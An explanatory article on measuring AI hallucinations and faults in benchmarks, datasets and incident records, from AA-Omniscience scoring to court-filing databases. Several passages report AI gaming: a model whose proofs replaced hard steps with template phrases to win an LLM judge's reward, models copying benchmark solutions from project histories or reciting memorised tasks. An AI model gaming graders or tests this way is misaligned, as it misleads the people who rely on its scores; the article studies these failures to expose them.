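These figures are enough to work out how Fable 5.1 and Carbon differ. Fable 5.1's net score is 22 points below its share of right answers, so it must have been wrong on about 22% of questions. For Carbon, the page gives the net score and a hallucination rate of 11%. With $A$ for the share of right answers, $h$ for the hallucination rate and $S$ for the net score divided by 100,

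$$S = A - h(1-A), \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = \frac{S+h}{1+h} = \frac{0.54+0.11}{1.11} \approx 0.59$$

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Abstained or partially right | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | about 70% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

*Rounded, so a column may not add up to exactly 100%.*

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Carbon is much more likely to abstain when it lacks the answer. Excluding partial answers, about one in four of Fable 5.1's answers was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's.

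Which model comes out ahead depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues considered lowering it to half a point, because a full point is harsh enough to make a model that never answers look good. Rescoring the same answers with different penalties gives:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 56 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
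| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

With a penalty of half a point, the two models score almost the same. The higher penalties suit work in which an error does far more harm than a missing answer, such as checking the dose of a drug. Both models might have abstained more if their instructions had stated such penalties, as the four commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested did. AA-Omniscience adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Its instructions don't mention the penalty and only express a general preference for honesty, so part of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Carbon may come from how they interpret that preference.

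Argon abstains even more readily, with a hallucination rate of 4%. It isn't among the top three on net score, so its score is at most 46. Together, these figures mean it answered at most about 48% of questions correctly. If it was close to that limit, it nearly matched Fable 5.1's net score while getting about 2% of all questions wrong, compared with 22% for Fable 5.1.

The original questions provide a clearer example of two very different models with the same net score. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Argon was right on 51% of them with a hallucination rate of 15%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right on 63% with a rate of 51%. Both sets of figures give a net score of about 44, and the September 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard lists the same score for Astra. For every hundred questions, Astra gave twelve more right answers than Argon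 and nearly twelve more wrong ones. (Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* puts Astra's rate at 54%. That would fit the score of 43 that Astra got at another setting.)

The hallucination rate can be just as misleading on its own. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on that September leaderboard, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost every question. Journalists also confuse the hallucination rate with the net score. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model "least likely to hallucinate" because it had the highest net score, although Argon had a lower hallucination rate.

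Small differences in net score mean little. Jackson and colleagues ran the original test ten times on several models and found very little variation, but repeating the same questions can't show how much the result depends on which questions were chosen. If the 3,000 questions are a random sample of similar questions, Fable 5.1's net score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Its 2-point gap to Opus 5.5 could be due to chance, but its 8-point gap to Carbon probably isn't. The ranking also changes quickly, and Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* already has a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, at the top of the company's general index.

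### Short questions and long texts

Earlier tests of short factual questions often combined right answers and abstentions in other ways. SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, measures the share of attempted answers that are right. Its F-score is the harmonic mean of that share and the share of all questions answered correctly. Fable 5.1 and Carbon would tie with an F-score of 72% on the AA-Omniscience questions if partial answers count as abstentions.

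A long answer may contain dozens of claims, so it is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. FActScore, a 2023 method, splits a text into individual claims and checks each one, so unlike the birthday proof, it distinguishes one invented claim from ten. But a model can get every claim right by writing only three safe sentences, so such a test also has to measure how much the answer covers.

### Faithfulness to a document

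When a model summarises a text, the test checks whether the text supports the summary, so a model can fail by adding a true statement. If a report gives a company's profit but not its founding year, and the model adds the correct year from its training data, the summary is accurate but includes a detail the report doesn't support. A model that has learned more facts may be more likely to add such details.

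Tests differ in how strictly they check for hallucinations. In MLCR-AA, a set of 60 questions about long medical records, a panel of three models checks that an answer is complete and contains no claim that contradicts the record. If a record doesn't mention allergies and the tested model writes that the patient has none, the answer could pass because nothing in the record contradicts it. The claim would still be unsupported and might be dangerous.

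Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 tests legal work such as memos and summaries of witness statements. Artificial Analysis gives a task no credit if the work contains a material hallucination or fails any other criterion, so leaving out a required fact also scores zero. A model that is missing one such fact therefore can't lower its score by inventing it, whereas in AA-Omniscience it would do better to abstain.

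### Answers with search

A model with a search engine doesn't need to store every fact, but it has to detect when to look something up. Suppose Fable 5.1 and Carbon searched only when they would otherwise have abstained or given a partial answer, and got 90% of those questions right and the rest wrong. Carbon would be right on 92% of all questions and Fable 5.1 on 77%, because Fable 5.1's extra knowledge wouldn't make up for the questions it answered wrongly without searching. If both models searched for every answer, most of this difference would disappear.

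Knowledge still matters for search, because a model has to know what to look for. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a user who asks about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to other programs. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and base its answer on irrelevant pages. Tests of search therefore measure a combination of knowledge, judgement about when to search, and the ability to use the results, and the score also depends on the quality of the search engine.

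### Long conversations

In a conversation, a model also has to deal with its own earlier statements. HealthBench, an OpenAI test with 5,000 health conversations, gives the model a conversation to continue, and another model grades the reply against criteria written by physicians. The comparison is fair because every model gets the same conversations, but the test doesn't show how a model continues after it has made a false statement itself.

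Testing this requires the model to write all of its own messages, usually with a program playing the user. Each model then has a different conversation, and some conversations are harder than others. Researchers also have to decide how to count errors that build on each other. If a model invents a court case in its second message and relies on it in five later ones, that could count as one hallucination or six.

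### Why a model's rank changes

A model's rank can depend heavily on what is measured. Fable 5.1 gives the most right answers on AA-Omniscience v1.1 and has the third-highest net score, but Tom's Hardware puts it 10 points behind Carbon (49 to 59) on the company's general Intelligence Index, an average of nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of this index and avoiding hallucination another 5%. By these weights, AA-Omniscience accounts for only about 2 of the 10 points, which Carbon gains because abstaining helps it more than knowing less hurts it. The rest come from tests of coding, science and office work, which depend much less on recalling obscure facts.

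Rankings also change between subjects within the same test. When the test launched, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, came seventh in science and sixteenth overall. A hospital choosing a model would learn more from the health scores than from the overall score.

### Hard questions and ordinary ones

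Artificial Analysis selects questions that are difficult for leading models, so Fable 5.1's 22% doesn't measure its error rate in ordinary use. If it answered 98% of everyday questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 70% of the rest, it would be wrong only 1.4% of the time.

A model's hallucination rate can also change with the questions. Argon's was 15% on the original set and 4% on version 1.1, while Fable 5.1's stayed near 70%. Wrong answer keys in the original set may have added a few false errors to every model's total, which matters most for a model that makes few real errors. The new questions may also be easier to recognise as obscure, so a cautious model abstains more often.

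Ordinary requests differ from test questions in other ways. Few users tell a model that they would prefer no answer to a wrong one, and many ask for things that encourage invention, such as the citations in Naboulsi's experiment. In everyday use, a model can give an answer and warn that it is unsure, whereas AA-Omniscience requires the answer alone. All the test's original questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions may favour OpenAI's models.

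### Mistakes by the grading model

The grading instructions that Jackson and colleagues published draw fine distinctions. If a feature first appeared in version 1.5.0 of a program, the answer "1.5" counts as incorrect, and therefore as a hallucination. If a company's profit was 28 million dollars, "28.1 million" is partially correct, but in another example, where the company earned 100 million, "100.2 million" is fully correct. If a model answers that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, then names two people who might have, the response counts as an abstention, so the model can guess in this way without risking a penalty.

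Grading errors matter most for models that are rarely wrong. A grader that rejected one right answer in fifty would add about 1 percentage point to the wrong-answer rate of a model like Argon, whose total rate was only about 2%. The same fault would hardly be noticeable for Fable 5.1.

Artificial Analysis first graded AA-Omniscience with a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which it chose because the model agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives did. In August 2026, it replaced a later Gemini grader with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and changed the graders of two other tests at the same time. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that most models' scores on the Intelligence Index changed by less than a point. Their AA-Omniscience scores could have changed more, because that test is only one part of the index.

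### Leaked questions

A model that has trained on a test's questions can answer them without knowing much else about the subject. Artificial Analysis therefore published only a tenth of the original questions and dropped the published ones from version 1.1. It then released a new public set. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private sets had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points.

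This comparison dates from the launch of version 1.1, when the models had had little or no chance to train on the new public questions. It shows that the two sets are about equally hard, which gives Artificial Analysis a baseline. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably trained on them. A leak of the private questions would be harder to detect, because a model could then do equally well on both sets.

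Developers can also raise their scores without seeing any of the questions. The hallucination rate now counts towards a widely reported index, so they have a reason to train their models to abstain on short factual questions that come with this kind of instruction. Such training might not make a model hallucinate much less when it drafts a report or a letter. To check, a researcher could request documents that depend on the same facts, without mentioning abstaining, and count how many of the facts the model makes up.

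## Audits of datasets

Auditors check datasets for faulty test questions and training examples. A model's score on a test depends on the answer key, and Artificial Analysis had to correct faulty questions when it revised AA-Omniscience. Training sets are too large to read in full. One person reading a page a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 5,700 years to read a billion web pages. Auditors therefore read a sample, or have a program pick out the items most likely to be faulty.

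### Samples and duplicates

If an auditor reads 400 randomly chosen pages and finds 20 faulty ones, the estimated fault rate for the whole dataset is 5%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The margin depends on the number of pages read, not on the size of the dataset, so a small sample can measure the rate of a common fault even in a very large dataset.

A random sample can miss rare faults. Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents in their largest training set. If those documents were of ordinary length, a random sample of 10,000 documents from that set would have less than a 2% chance of including any of them.

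Programs can find duplicates without anyone reading the text. For near copies, they compare the phrases that two documents contain. If $A$ and $B$ are the documents' sets of five-word phrases, their similarity is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two news reports with 100 phrases each, 80 of them shared, have a similarity of 80/120, or 67%.

Comparing every pair among a million documents would take about 500 billion comparisons. A common shortcut is to put all phrases in a random order and record which of each document's phrases comes first. Two documents have the same first phrase with probability $J$, because every phrase in their combined set is equally likely to come first, and the documents match only if both contain the phrase that does. Over 100 random orders, the news reports should match about 67 times and unrelated documents hardly ever.

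Wu cites studies in which 3 to 14% of the tokens in collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, are in passages that appear almost unchanged in several documents. Such figures depend on how similar two passages must be to count as duplicates, and can change a lot if the auditor counts documents instead of tokens.

### Labels that a model disputes

Many datasets pair each example with a label, such as "cat" for a photo. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to find wrong labels with a model trained on the same flawed data. The program trains the model on part of the data, has it predict the labels of the rest, and repeats this until every example has a prediction. It predicts labels only for examples left out of training because a model trained on a mislabelled photo might reproduce the wrong label.

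Suppose the predictions for eight photos are:

| Photo | Label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C | cat | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| D | cat | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| E | dog | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| F | dog | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| G | dog | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| H | dog | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The threshold for each class is the average probability that the model assigns to that class on examples with that label. For cats this is $(0.95+0.90+0.85+0.10)/4 = 0.70$, and for dogs it is 0.625. Separate thresholds are useful because a model may assign generally higher probabilities to one class than to another.

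The program then counts a photo as a likely dog if its dog probability reaches 0.625, and as a likely cat if its cat probability reaches 0.70. Photo D has the label "cat" but counts as a dog. The model also rates photo H as more likely a cat than a dog, but H's cat probability of 0.60 is below the threshold. H therefore counts as neither, as does G. That leaves three likely cats and one likely dog among the photos labelled "cat", and two likely dogs among those labelled "dog". The program scales the second group up to its full size of four and estimates that one label in eight is wrong. It flags D, the photo whose label has the lowest probability relative to the alternative.

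The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. It allows for a leopard being labelled "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but it treats a blurred photo of a leopard as no more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one. Real labelling errors probably don't follow this rule exactly.

### Errors in ten test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied the method to ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Five crowd workers checked each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they checked only a random sample. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

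| Test set | Contents | Confirmed errors among checked flags | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 15 of 100 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 54 of 275 | 0.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 725 of 1,310 | 2.9% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 2,916 of 5,440 | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 1,870 of 2,500 | 10.1% |

The average label error rate across the ten datasets was 3.3%. Workers confirmed only about half of the flagged errors, and a much smaller share in the cleanest datasets. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the flags on CIFAR-10 matched poorly with the errors that people recognise. The method saves reviewers time, but they still need to check what it flags.

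The flagging method also misses errors, so 3.3% is a minimum. Experts who examined 1,000 unflagged ImageNet photos, one from each class, judged 16% of them mislabelled. Northcutt and colleagues therefore estimated ImageNet's true error rate at nearly 20%, more than three times their first figure for the dataset.

Much of the difference depends on what counts as an error. In over half of the unflagged photos that the experts rejected, the given label was correct but another also fitted, as when a photo shows two objects. Only 3.2% of the unflagged photos clearly belonged to a different class. Counting only such clear cases among both flagged and unflagged photos would give an error rate of roughly 5 to 6%. The experts initially agreed on only 77% of the photos and settled the rest by discussion.

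Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of 34 image classifiers on the whole test set, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled photos alone. On those photos, NASNet fell from first to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes.

Part of the reversal may come from how the photos were selected, though. A similar model, ResNet-50, flagged the photos, and a photo entered this group only if people agreed with its alternative label. This gives ResNet-50 and similar models an advantage, and ResNet-50 came second.

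### Machine-written text

Text written by language models is harder to audit for than wrong labels, because a reader often can't confirm that a model wrote it. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) write that any large collection of web text must be presumed to contain machine-written text "to an unknown degree".

Authors' own statements provide some direct evidence of AI use. *AI in math*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. But an author may acknowledge using AI to find a proof after writing the paper unaided, or may use AI to write the paper without mentioning it.

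An automatic detector can give an estimate for the web only if its own error rates are known. Suppose it flags a share $f$ of all pages, including a share $a$ of the human-written ones and a share $d$ of the machine-written ones. The true share of machine-written pages is then

$$\frac{f-a}{d-a}$$

Suppose a detector flags 20% of the pages in a dataset. If it catches 80% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, then 20% of the pages are machine-written. If it wrongly flags 15% of human-written pages instead, only about 8% are machine-written. Both error rates can change as new models appear and as the detector is used on new kinds of text.

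Myakala and colleagues score whole collections instead of single documents, so that errors on individual documents partly average out. Their program measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models' predictability scores for the text differ. They expect these scores to differ less on machine-written text. The program then compares these measurements with those of text from before language models were widely used.

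Legal documents, clinical notes and computer code are naturally repetitive, so they can look machine-written. With a simple threshold, the program raised four times as many false alarms as intended. A more careful calibration brought the rate close to the target. The score also ranked collections by how contaminated they were when the machine-written text came from model families not used to develop it. The tests were small, in English, and used text from small open models, so they don't show how well the method would detect a leading model's output.

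### Broken tasks in AI benchmarks

Flaws in AI benchmarks received much more attention in 2026, when two organisations audited benchmarks that they had themselves promoted. SWE-bench Verified, published by OpenAI, consists of 500 bugs in real software. A model must fix each bug and pass hidden tests written for the original fix. Three experts had reviewed every task before publication.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentioned that name, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another, the tests covered three faults, but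 the description covered only one.

The 59.4% covers only the tasks the engineers examined, which a model often failed, so it isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. About 82 tasks were faulty, which is at least 16% of the 500. Selecting tasks this way would tend to miss tests that are too lenient, since models pass those. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which leaves about 96 failures, up to 82 of which could have been on faulty tasks.

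OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from that benchmark, done with Anthropic's Claude. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked the required function. In one task, only a wrong solution could pass, because the original programmers had mistakenly made "is not one of" do the same as "is one of", and the benchmark had copied the tests from before they fixed the mistake.

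OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. The engineers were more than twice as likely as the agents to name lenient tests as the main fault. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, although neither group reviewed the unflagged ones.

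By then the best score had risen to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even if that model solved every sound task, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, and models may also have guessed or remembered hidden requirements. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

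Epoch AI found a similar problem in FrontierMath, its set of very hard math problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Expert mathematicians had written and checked all of these problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but kept the rankings broadly similar.

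### How faulty items distort reliability

The errors can matter even when rankings stay stable, because people also use scores to judge how often a model fails. Like grading errors, faulty items distort the scores of the most reliable models most. Suppose 5% of a test's items are faulty and every model fails them. A model that fails 1% of the sound items appears to fail about 6% of the test, and one that fails 2% of them appears to fail about 7%.

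Lenient items, by contrast, make unreliable models look dependable. A benchmark with both faults may produce a plausible average score even though many individual answers are graded incorrectly.

### Faulty tests as rewards

Faulty items can do more damage when developers use them for reinforcement learning. Many current methods compare a model's several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above average. Suppose eight attempts all repair a fault correctly, but the hidden test accepts only one function name. If none uses that name, all eight score zero and the model learns nothing. If one does, training reinforces that attempt and makes the other seven correct repairs less likely. Training on the task with the reversed operator would reward the wrong solution, and lenient tests would reward a model for stopping before it had finished the job.

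A faulty grader can have a similar effect. *How MiniMax Turned a Reward-Hacking Disaster Into Olympiad Gold* (2026), a podcast, describes how the AI company MiniMax trained a model to write mathematical proofs, with a single language model as the judge. The scores rose, but the proofs grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and over 80% of them followed the same template. Phrases such as "it can be shown that" replaced the difficult steps. This is a secondhand account of one training run, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

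### From a fault in the data to a fault in the model

Developers keep most leading models' training data secret, so outsiders can't audit it directly, but they can test whether a model recites a particular text. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash recited one task's description and fix when given only the task's ID. Reciting a text is strong evidence that it was in the training data, but a model that can't recite a text may still have trained on it.

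Finding a text in the training data also doesn't establish how it affected the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description didn't mention. Memory evidently helped, but the model may have learned about the parameter from the software's public release notes, which a human programmer could also have read.

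Repairing the data and training again, as in the copper simulations, is a better test. Northcutt and colleagues did this with ImageNet's training labels, and their classifiers became moderately more accurate. Myakala and colleagues fine-tuned models on text contaminated with machine-written material and found no loss of accuracy they could attribute to the contamination, at least at their small scale. They also warn that a filter that removes more text than is contaminated can do harm too.

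## Records of failures in use

An incident record starts from a failure somebody noticed in ordinary use, such as an invented case in a lawyer's brief or a chatbot that keeps printing the same sentence, whereas an audit looks for faults in data whether or not they have done any harm. Incident records can show that a failure happens and what harm it does, but they rarely show how often it happens or why.

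### A database of invented court cases

Courts document hallucination unusually well, because judges give written reasons and anyone can check whether a cited case exists. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting court decisions involving hallucinations in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had noticed how little data there was on hallucinations while discussing the limits of language models in law. By 23 November 2026, his database listed 2,334 cases from dozens of countries.

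Charlotin finds the cases in *AI Hallucination Cases* through referrals and targeted searches, and he uses software to help extract and tag the details. He sets two main conditions for an entry. The court must do more than mention the use of AI in passing, and it must find or imply that someone relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side isn't enough, although he makes exceptions for some decisions in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed.

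The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. Two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a document citing at least six decisions that don't exist. When the court and their opponents questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023, the judge ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000.

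Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, analysed a copy of the database from 12 October 2026, when it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. In 885 of the American cases, the person responsible had no lawyer, and 587 involved a lawyer. Only 116 of the lawyers' cases record a professional sanction. Where lawyers' cases include a sum of money, the median is $3,000 and the highest is about $110,000, but some of these sums are legal fees, not fines.

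The database contains little information about which models are to blame, because only 117 of the 587 lawyers' cases name a tool. ChatGPT comes up most often, in about 57 of them, but that may only mean that more lawyers use it. Between 30 and 40 cases name a product sold specifically to lawyers.

### Why the count is incomplete

The number of entries, $N$, depends on three things:

$$N = U \times h \times d$$

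Here $U$ is the number of court filings that people write with AI, $h$ is the share of those that contain hallucinated material, and $d$ is the share of the faulty filings that reach the database. Only $N$ is known. Charlotin logged 376 cases for the third quarter of 2026. There would be about that many if people wrote 100,000 filings with AI, 0.5% were faulty, and three quarters of the faulty ones reached the database. There would also be that many if people wrote a million, 1% were faulty, and fewer than 4% of the faulty ones reached the database.

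A faulty filing reaches the database only if somebody looks up the citation, the judge mentions the problem in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. He says his coverage of the United States is strong because court information is more accessible there. But most American cases go through state courts, and Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that only the federal courts keep their filings in one place. A separate British list, described by Lee (2026) in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 cases in October 2026, but its total isn't directly comparable because it also includes suspected cases.

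Some errors are also much easier to spot than others. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were citations to nonexistent cases, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. Free software can now check whether a case exists, but someone has to read the case to discover that it doesn't support the argument, so the true share of misdescribed cases is probably higher than 26%. Hicks also cites tests in which leading models made unnecessary concessions on their client's behalf, an error that would give a judge little reason to suspect AI.

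Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts, because he thinks there are few cases "all things considered". The total is small compared with the number of lawsuits, but most lawsuits may not involve AI, and nobody knows how many filings involve it.

### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

One American case shows that a court can find out a lot about a hallucination but may never learn everything about it. In December 2024, the toy company Flycatcher sued several online sellers for trademark infringement and unfair competition. Steven Feldman, a lawyer who practised alone, represented one of them, Affable Avenue. He asked the federal court in New York to dismiss the claim in a brief that cited cases that didn't exist.

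Joel MacMull, who represented another of the sellers, told the judge about the bogus citations in Feldman's brief. MacMull was on the same side of the lawsuit as Feldman, although NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* credits opposing counsel with the discovery. Judge Failla wrote that she was "dismayed" to learn that Feldman might have used a language model to write the brief. Law360's *NY Judge Wants Atty To Explain Bogus AI Citations* reports that she postponed a decision on sanctions and called a conference for 14 August 2025 so that Feldman could explain himself.

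Three days before the conference, MacMull reported a false citation in one of Feldman's newer briefs. Feldman apologised the next day for what he called a "clerical error", according to Law360's *Atty Apologizes For Citation Error In IP Dispute* (2025). The judge eventually identified three filings that cited nonexistent cases or attributed quotations to the wrong source.

On 5 February 2026, Failla struck out Affable Avenue's submissions and entered a default judgment against it, so the company lost without a ruling on whether it had infringed the trademark. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) reproduces passages in which she objects that Feldman kept filing text he hadn't checked, even after court orders and the threat of sanctions, and that few of his answers in person were true. She didn't object to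 lawyers using AI for research. Affable Avenue's remaining remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice.

The court couldn't establish where the false citations came from, even though it had the briefs, months to investigate and the power to question their author, Feldman. He admitted that the citations "did not exist" and gave no coherent explanation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Thick on Words but Thin on Substance* (2026) reproduces the judge's list of possibilities. An AI program might have invented the cases in the first draft, Feldman might have copied the wrong details from Google Scholar, or another court's decision might have misled him. A researcher couldn't learn from this case which model failed or on what prompt.

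The penalty doesn't measure how badly the model failed either, because sanctions depend heavily on what a lawyer does after someone finds the mistake. In another case that Vaquill AI describes, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming.

### Falling numbers and growing use

The *AI Hallucination Cases* database grew quickly. Willison (2025) gives an early total in a blog post of the same name, and Social Science Space gives the total for December 2025.

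| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 |
| Mid-December 2025 | 719 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Some of this growth came from older decisions that Charlotin found later, so the number of cases in each period is a better measure of how fast the problem was growing than the total. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) also reports a fall in the second and third quarters. Legal Reader writes that the problem is accelerating in the United States, citing 574 cases in the first half of 2026 and 526 in all of 2025. These reports can both be right, since the numbers could have fallen during 2026 from a level well above that of 2025.

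Part of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026 if he dates cases by the court's decision. The database held only 719 cases in mid-December 2025, so he must have added many older decisions since then, even allowing for those made in the last two weeks of that year. The third quarter would need 86 more cases, or 23%, to match the first quarter's current figure. The first quarter may also gain some, but Charlotin has had six more months to find those.

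AI use has meanwhile risen. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students who work at a firm for the summer, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of AI-assisted filings also rose by a fifth between the first and third quarters, recorded cases per filing fell by about a third. This estimate is very rough because most cases in the database involve people who represent themselves, and summer associates are a poor guide to how they use AI. The survey also measures how many people use AI, not how much they use it.

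Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* offers some support for this, reporting an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, in which recent models almost never cited nonexistent sources. But the number of incidents can rise even as models become more reliable. The same article quotes Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher, who says that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

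One controlled test of legal citations suggests the opposite. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked over 8,000 citations. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than earlier models. Newer models also cited more cases per document, which gives each document more chances to contain a false one. The test doesn't cover models released in 2026, so Charlotin may still be right about those.

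Better checking could also explain the decline. A lawyer who has read about *Mata* may look up every citation, and legal software increasingly does so automatically. Then $h$ would fall even if the models invented as many cases as before. Or judges may be so used to false citations that they deal with them informally, which would lower $d$. The court records aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. They do suggest that a filing written with AI was less likely to end up in the database in late 2026 than at the start of the year, unless many more decisions from the later months come to light.

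### Gemini's repeated self-criticism

Nobody keeps a similar list for loops. Most public cases start with a screenshot, as in the summer of 2025, when Google's chatbot Gemini began filling its answers with self-criticism. PC Gamer describes a case in which Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a user's coding bug. It listed everything it was a disgrace to, from its profession to "all possible and impossible universes", then printed "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

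The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates the reports of Gemini calling itself a failure to between June and early August 2025. In a June case mentioned in Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'*, the chatbot also deleted the code it had written. On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called the problem an "annoying infinite looping bug". Windows Central reports that a spokesperson told Ars Technica that Google had already made updates to reduce the problem and was working on a full solution.

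Digital Watch's *Google works to curb Gemini's endless self-criticism*, which credits Ars Technica, reports that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini's traffic. Outsiders could not have calculated this from screenshots, because only Google knows how many conversations Gemini has. The figure is only an upper limit, so the actual rate could be one conversation in 200 or one in a million. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, 1% would be a million conversations.

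Calling the repetition a "bug" doesn't explain its cause either. The repetition fits the experiments in which repeated text made further repetition more likely, and a series of failed repairs would supply plenty of similar text. A fault in the software around the model could also have contributed. To determine the cause, a researcher would need the full conversations and the model.

The episode probably became famous because of the content of the text. If Gemini had printed a line of code 86 times, few users would have posted it and no newspaper would have covered it. Public reports may therefore miss most loops people encounter and give a misleading idea of a typical one.

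### Agent programs without a limit

Agents can also loop in the background, where nobody takes a screenshot, so *When Agents Do Not Stop* looks for loops in the code of published agents. The researchers collected 6,549 Python projects from the code-sharing site GitHub and wrote a program to find places where an agent could keep calling a model or a tool without an effective limit. The program found 340 candidates, a language model narrowed them down to 74, and human reviewers confirmed 68 in 47 projects. The reviewers found that the other six candidates had a limit that the program had failed to detect.

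One of the confirmed loops is in a project called bisheng, which lets a language model search the web. It works as follows:

1. The program sends the conversation to the model.
2. The model returns a reply, together with a code for why the reply ended. One possible code means that the model wants to use a tool.
3. If the tool is a web search, the program adds the request and a tool message to the conversation.
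4. If the code still says that the model wants a tool, the program goes back to step 1. Otherwise, it returns the reply to the user.

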